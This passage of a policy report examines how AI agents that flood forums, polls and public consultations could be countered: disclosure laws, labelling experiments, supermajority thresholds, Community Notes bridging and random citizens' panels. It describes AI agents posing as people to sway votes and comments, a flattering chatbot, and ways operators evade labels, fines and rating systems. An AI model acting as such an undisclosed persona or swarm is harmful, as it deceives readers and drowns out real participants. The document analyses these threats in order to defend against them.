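The duty to announce an AI does not cover every use. If a hired worker has a chatbot write replies for 50 personas and posts them by hand, the guidelines count the AI's contact with readers as indirect, so the chatbot need not announce itself. The worker's employer might still have to label some of the text. Platforms that only host other people's material have no labelling duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty as deployers, but the company that provides a personal agent must still build in disclosure. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently.

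California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it bans people from using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under the law. It sets no penalty, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. They would have to prove that the operator intended to deceive people, and a forum poll about a street would probably not count as an election. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring bots to identify themselves regardless of the operator's intent.

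Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user might think it was human. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to platforms and users as well as AI companies. AI services must put hidden marks in the files they generate and add visible labels to material that could mislead people. Users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the strength of the evidence. The measures leave punishment to existing laws. China's internet regulator had already begun a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, which targeted missing labels among other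 things. The measures cover only content, so they would not require a platform to label 200 agents that only press "like".

### Do labels change how people respond?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of disclosure that Article 50 requires. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured support before and after on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbot worked in the same way for everyone, but the information beside it varied:

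| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---:|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although almost everyone remembered seeing it. Revealing what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence. People who saw its instructions also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind it.

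The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. A forum member who believes she is arguing with a neighbour would learn much more from the same label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't settle whether labels help in social media feeds. But they cite earlier experiments in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and in which a conversation was about as persuasive whether people thought their partner was human or AI.

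A forum could apply the more successful approach by having an account state that it argues for closing the street on behalf of a named property company. Readers would depend on the operator to describe its aim truthfully. People might also get used to the notices and stop reading them.

Labels have had mixed effects on trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A basic AI label changed each measured perception by less than 0.08 standard deviations. Explicit warnings about flattery reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16–0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how readily people took its advice. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made people rate written articles as less accurate, though the wider effects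 were limited.

The group chats run by Song and colleagues suggested that people may conform to agents even when they know the agents are machines. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had people talk to a persuasive agent alongside a second agent. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument, and less when it resisted. The experiment did not compare labelled agents with unlabelled ones, so it can't show how much conformity a label would remove. In the game of describing shapes, people were only somewhat less willing to copy partners they believed were AI.

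Account labels may be most useful for helping readers estimate how many people hold a view, but none of these experiments tested that effect. Someone can find an agent's argument convincing and still not count its vote when judging the town's opinion.

Labels can also hurt honest users. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treated a message labelled AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If the high-street shopkeeper has to label her page to the council, a councillor may take her less seriously than a neighbour with better English, even though her objection is sincere.

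### When some operators don't comply

The main weakness of a disclosure rule is that only honest operators follow it. Readers may then trust deceptive accounts more than before, because they assume that anything without a label comes from a person. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* raises this concern about unlabeled false material.

The town forum shows how much depends on compliance. On the day that 100 members and 200 agents post 1,100 comments between them, suppose the forum hides every comment that carries an AI label. A reader still gets through 22 of the remaining comments, in random order:

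| Agents' comments with a label | Comments left | Share written by people | Chance that a reader sees a given member's comment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,100 | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 600 | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 200 | 50% | 11% |
| 99% | 110 | 91% | 20% |

Suppose agents post 1,000 comments and people post 100. If half of the agents' comments are labelled, a reader who assumes that a person wrote every unlabelled comment will be wrong five times out of six. If 99% are labelled, the reader will usually be right, which will make the ten remaining disguised comments especially believable. Each additional label still reduces crowding out, however. Labels would therefore help most against a flood from personal agents, because their makers have a reputation to protect and a legal duty to disclose.

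Supporters of disclosure rules reply that a rule also affects deceptive operators, because hiding that an agent is a machine becomes an offence. A platform could remove an undeclared agent without deciding whether its comments were true, and a regulator could fine its operator without proving that anyone changed their vote. Platforms could also focus their detectors on the smaller number of accounts without labels.

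A fine deters only operators who might be caught and made to pay. A small EU company with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €30,000. If it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost of concealment is at most €300, which a client's fee could easily cover. For a large company, the maximum fine is at least €15 million, so at the same odds the maximum expected cost is at least €150,000. An Iranian state agency can ignore the fine. The rule might have more effect on commercial operators that regulators can reach, such as the French agency to which Anthropic traced 70 fake news sites.

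Schroeder and colleagues suggest pressuring platforms instead, by excluding those that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. That would avoid having to find each operator, but it would give platforms a reason to remove doubtful accounts too readily.

### Changing what readers see

A platform can also reduce machines' influence by leaving declared agents' likes and votes out of the totals, or by showing them in a separate count. The town's poll would then read 70 to 30 against the closure. But if a member had asked a personal agent to cast her only vote, leaving it out would exclude a real person's choice. A forum could avoid this by counting the member once, whether she or her agent voted, provided it could confirm that the agent was hers.

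Ranking agents' posts lower would save readers' attention without deleting anything. Wikipedia does something similar for approved bots. Their accounts carry a flag, and the list of recent changes hides flagged edits by default so that volunteers can concentrate on edits by people, though anyone can choose to show the bots' edits. This works partly because bot operators gain little from attention and have no reason to avoid the flag. An operator who wants a street closed needs attention, so lower ranking would give that operator more reason to disguise agents as people.

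Sites can hide early vote counts without identifying anyone. This would weaken the effect that Muchnik and colleagues found, in which one false up-vote attracted real ones. Reddit lets forum moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. Voters then can't see a score that might influence them, but if the hidden votes still decide which comments appear first, an operator can still use fake votes to move a comment up. Showing new comments in random order would prevent that, but it would also bury some good ones.

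Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" for agents that nobody has declared. These would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let each user hide them or move them down. The scoring could happen on the user's own device, which would protect privacy. If platforms pooled users' feedback, however, a swarm could vote to approve its own posts. They also warn that ranking systems flooded with AI posts may fall back on fame and follower numbers, which would push down ordinary people's posts as well as the machines'.

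### Free speech and anonymity

Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that laws requiring bots to identify themselves could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech, even if they neither ban a message nor name its author. People use bots for jokes, art and criticism as well as deception. A law that covers all bots would burden a harmless poetry bot but would not apply to people paid to post comments.

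A narrower law can answer part of this objection. California's law applies only to deception about sales and elections, and the EU has lighter disclosure rules for deepfakes in artistic and satirical works. But a narrow law will also miss more cases, as the poll about the high street shows.

Enforcement raises a harder problem because it could expose anonymous people. Suppose a resident criticises the council under a false name, writes fluently and posts at night. If someone accuses her of being an undeclared bot, she may have to reveal who she is to clear herself. US courts have long protected anonymous political speech, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. If the resident has a personhood credential, she could use it to prove she is human without giving her name. Regulators could also require the accuser to produce evidence first.

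Lamo and Calo also fear that disclosure laws would give private companies and other governments a basis for censorship. Once every automated account is labeled, a platform or a government can block them all together, including any that republish banned news. Letting readers choose their own filters would reduce this danger on platforms, but it would not stop a government that controls the network.

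The EU's guidance that agents should disclose whom they act for makes the conflict worse, because a dissident may use an agent so that nobody can connect her with a post. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to admit the agents they want and limit their activity without tying each request to a particular sender. As with anonymous rate-limited tokens, this privacy would prevent readers from telling when many posts came from the same person.

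## Can votes and consultations be designed so that numbers alone do not win?

Organisers can make numbers matter less by weighing arguments, requiring a larger majority for change, rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree, or choosing participants at random. These designs work against different kinds of flooding, but each makes change harder or leaves some people with less say.

### Comments are not votes

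US law already requires agencies to weigh comments on proposed regulations rather than count them. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), explains that when someone challenges a regulation in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered any comment that raised a significant issue. Reeve Bull, who co-wrote a report on mass comments for ACUS, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* that courts will uphold the agency's decision if it gives a reasoned explanation. So if 200 agents make the same objection, the agency needs to answer it only once.

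Lawyers disagree about whether the number of comments should count for anything. The law lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", and a simple preference is arguably a view. Mendelson, a senior fellow at ACUS, urged it not to imply that mass comments are irrelevant, because agencies often learn from ordinary people. Another senior fellow, Richard Pierce, warned against treating the process as a referendum. Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs*, asks what repetitive comments add if agencies read comments but don't count them. One answer is that a large number of genuine objections gives an agency reason to expect resistance, even though it doesn't show what share of the public objects. ACUS took no position on how much weight numbers should have.

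In practice, totals still influence people. An official or a journalist can compare two totals in seconds, but has to read the comments to compare the arguments. In the net neutrality dispute, both camps behaved as if the side with more comments would win, according to the blog Notice & Comment. The duty to answer arguments applies only to agencies, so a state legislator or a town councillor can give a total as much weight as they like.

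Grouping duplicates saves staff time. In 2024, Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, reported that one agency had used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At five minutes each, reading only the distinct comments would take 2,500 hours instead of 25,000. If the software also grouped comments by argument, staff could give a single answer to 10,000 AI-written versions of one point.

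But grouping can't show how many real people hold a view, and it does little against a flood of different arguments. An operator could have each of 200 agents raise a different plausible problem, such as a miscalculated cost or an overlooked species. Staff would have to check every one, which could take longer than dealing with a million copies of one letter.

ACUS also advises agencies to say what specific information they need. A council that asks when high street shops receive deliveries will learn more from one shopkeeper than from 200 agents that only say yes or no.

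### A majority large enough to allow for fakes

Organisers of a poll can require more than a simple majority for change. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) worked out how large the majority must be if a given share of the votes may be fake.

In the worst case, every fake vote supports the change. Real voters cast the remaining 1 − *s* of the votes, and more than half of them must agree. The change therefore needs more than this share of all votes:

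*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

If 20 of 100 votes may be fake, a change needs more than 60 votes to ensure that most real voters support it. All 20 fake votes could be in favor, so more than 40 of the 80 real votes must be too.

The rule is much harder on supporters of change if no fake votes for it. They then need more than 60 of the 80 real votes, or 75%. In general, they need more than (1 + *s*)/(2(1 − *s*)) of the real votes:

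| Share of votes that may be fake | Share of all votes that change must exceed | Share of real votes it must exceed if no fake supports it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

Once a third of the votes are fake, real voters can't pass anything by themselves, even if they all agree. An operator that opposes change benefits twice, because its accounts vote no and their presence raises the threshold. The rule is based on the assumption that keeping things as they are is the safe choice, but if the high street is dangerous, this bias could lead to deaths.

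In the town forum's poll, agents cast 200 of the 300 votes, so no threshold could have both protected the members and let them pass a change. If all 1,000 members had voted, the agents would have cast a sixth of the votes. The closure would have needed more than 700 of the 1,200 votes, so even with every agent in favour, at least 501 members would have had to support it.

Shahaf and colleagues assume that everyone votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) allow for abstentions in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, of which ten are fake and 20 belong to real members who abstain. In the worst case, all the abstainers oppose a proposed change and all the fakes vote for it. To be sure that more than 45 of the 90 real members support the change, the forum must then require more than 55 of the 80 votes cast, or about 69%.

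Meir and colleagues proved that a voting rule can both protect the real majority in every case and let real voters pass a change only if three times the fake share plus twice the abstaining share is below 100%. Even without fakes, more than half the members would have to vote. If those who vote are a random sample of the members, a rule can do both as long as fakes cast less than a third of the votes. But people with strong opinions are often more likely to vote, and turnout online can be very low. In one vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

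Organisers also have to estimate how many votes are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles, but a convincing AI persona might pass this check. If organisers allow for 10% fakes but the true share is 20%, a change could pass with the support of only 44% of real voters.

### Rewarding agreement across a divide

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging.

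Raters can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the software models each rating as:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without asking about anyone's politics. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

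For example, imagine two camps of equally generous raters with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, and an overall average of 0.2. All 90 raters from one camp find a note helpful, and all ten from the other don't. The formula explains most of the support by viewpoint and gives the note a helpfulness score of only 0.3, so X won't show it, despite 90% approval. A note that 80% of each camp finds helpful scores 0.6. In this example, the score depends on the average of the two camps' ratings, whatever their sizes, so another 1,000 supporters from the first camp would make no difference. (The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

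Bridging therefore resists a crowd that always votes the same way, but accounts can pretend to disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have faked agreement across viewpoints for up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes. The study tested only the core formula, without X's other protections, and X has since added defences against this kind of manipulation.

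Coordinated raters can also block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters, some of whom worked together to mark down helpful notes with a particular slant. When this group made up about 20% of raters, it suppressed every helpful note it targeted and left the others almost unaffected. In some polarised populations, a group of about 5% was enough to suppress most of the notes it targeted. The software normally filters out raters who often disagree with the final result, but the filter fails once there are enough of them to change that result.

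These percentages come from simulated people and a simplified version of the system. Truong and colleagues' data included more than 1.1 million raters on X, so 5% would mean about 58,000 accounts, although an operator targeting only a few notes might need far fewer. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes scoring each rater's quality. In tests, a randomly chosen honest rater scored higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one at least 95% of the time. But the corrupted raters followed simple patterns, such as always choosing "helpful", and a coordinated group could be harder to spot.

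### What happened when AI began writing notes

X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025, but only people may rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of work.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X limits the number of notes each AI writer can submit, based on how raters judged its earlier notes. The software subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number they approved, then divides by the total, leaving out undecided notes with few ratings. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. An operator can therefore submit far more notes by writing ones that raters approve than by writing more bad ones.

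AI's share of the notes rose quickly. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI wrote 7.4% of all notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. By September, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than a year earlier, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes.

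Whether AI notes seem better than human ones depends on which notes researchers compare. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but AI writers could choose posts where a note was more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more highly, but X displayed 13% of them and 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowered their scores.

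Raters' time is now the main limit, so more AI notes could crowd out human ones. According to Laprevotte, X displays only about one in ten notes, often hours after most people have seen the post. Human writers were not visibly discouraged by March 2026, when they were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, but AI did not yet write half of the displayed notes at that point. X's own AI writer also received only 22% of all ratings in June, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

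People still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only from those they are offered. X runs both the scoring system and the most productive note writer, which gives it considerable influence over what gets corrected and how. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can at least check the scores.

A council could look for compromises by using bridging, which favours proposals supported by people who normally disagree. For example, shopkeepers and cyclists might both support closing the high street after deliveries finish at 10 a.m. But if no proposal appeals to both sides, the council still has to choose. A true statement may also score badly because one side dislikes it.

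### Choosing participants at random

The council could keep the 200 agents out by contacting people at randomly chosen addresses, because an operator can't add homes to a town. It could send them a survey or ask them to join a citizens' panel, whose members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

The list from which panel members are drawn matters as much as the lottery itself. Suppose the council instead invited all 1,200 forum accounts to join a panel, and all 200 agents accepted but only 6% of the 1,000 real members did. Agents would make up 200 of the 260 volunteers, so a random draw would give them about 38 of the panel's 50 seats. Meeting in person or requiring personhood credentials would keep most agents out.

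Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned a citizens' panel called Climate Assembly UK. In late 2019, its organisers sent invitations to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people replied, just under 6%. The organisers chose members at random from those who replied, while matching the population on characteristics such as age, education, region and concern about climate change. The 108 members met over six weekends in 2020. The assembly cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 a member.

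Matching the population on these characteristics can't fully correct for the low response. People willing to give up six weekends may differ from everyone else in ways the organisers did not measure. A panel of 108 is also too small to measure public opinion precisely. Even a random panel of that size could differ from the country by about nine percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A random survey of 1,000 people would reduce that to about three points, but respondents would answer without first hearing the evidence or each other's arguments.

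Critics also object that a panel leaves out almost everyone. Someone aged 16 or over had roughly a one-in-500,000 chance of joining the climate assembly. A shopkeeper whose business depends on the high street might reasonably resent having less say than a neighbour on the panel who never goes there. The council could let her submit evidence, but she would still have no vote on the recommendations.

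In a theoretical proposal, Meir and colleagues explore a way to include more people. A few randomly chosen members would vote, and everyone else would pass their vote to the chosen member whose opinion was closest to their own. Fake accounts could still vote, so the result would need a larger majority than usual.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it resists | What it costs ordinary participants | Who has the most power over it |
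|---|---|---|---|
| Answering arguments | Many copies of one point | People who only state a preference have little influence | Officials who judge which points are significant, and the courts |
| Requiring a larger majority | Fake votes for change, if they are under a third of the total | A real majority may be unable to change anything | Whoever estimates the share of fakes |
| Bridging | Large crowds from one side | Accurate but divisive points may stay hidden | Whoever runs the scoring system |
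| Random selection from a verified list | Extra accounts | Most people have no seat | Whoever controls the list, the question and the evidence |

A council could combine several of these measures. It could invite arguments from everyone, including people who use AI agents to write, and have a randomly selected panel weigh the arguments without seeing how many people made each one. If the panel's recommendation then went to a public vote, a waiting period before the result took effect would give officials time to check for fake voters.

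The council would still choose the question. If it asked the panel only when to close the high street, the panel could not recommend keeping the street open, even if the council had drawn its members honestly. Letting the panel rewrite the question and call its own witnesses would reduce the council's control, but would take more of the members' time and the council's money.
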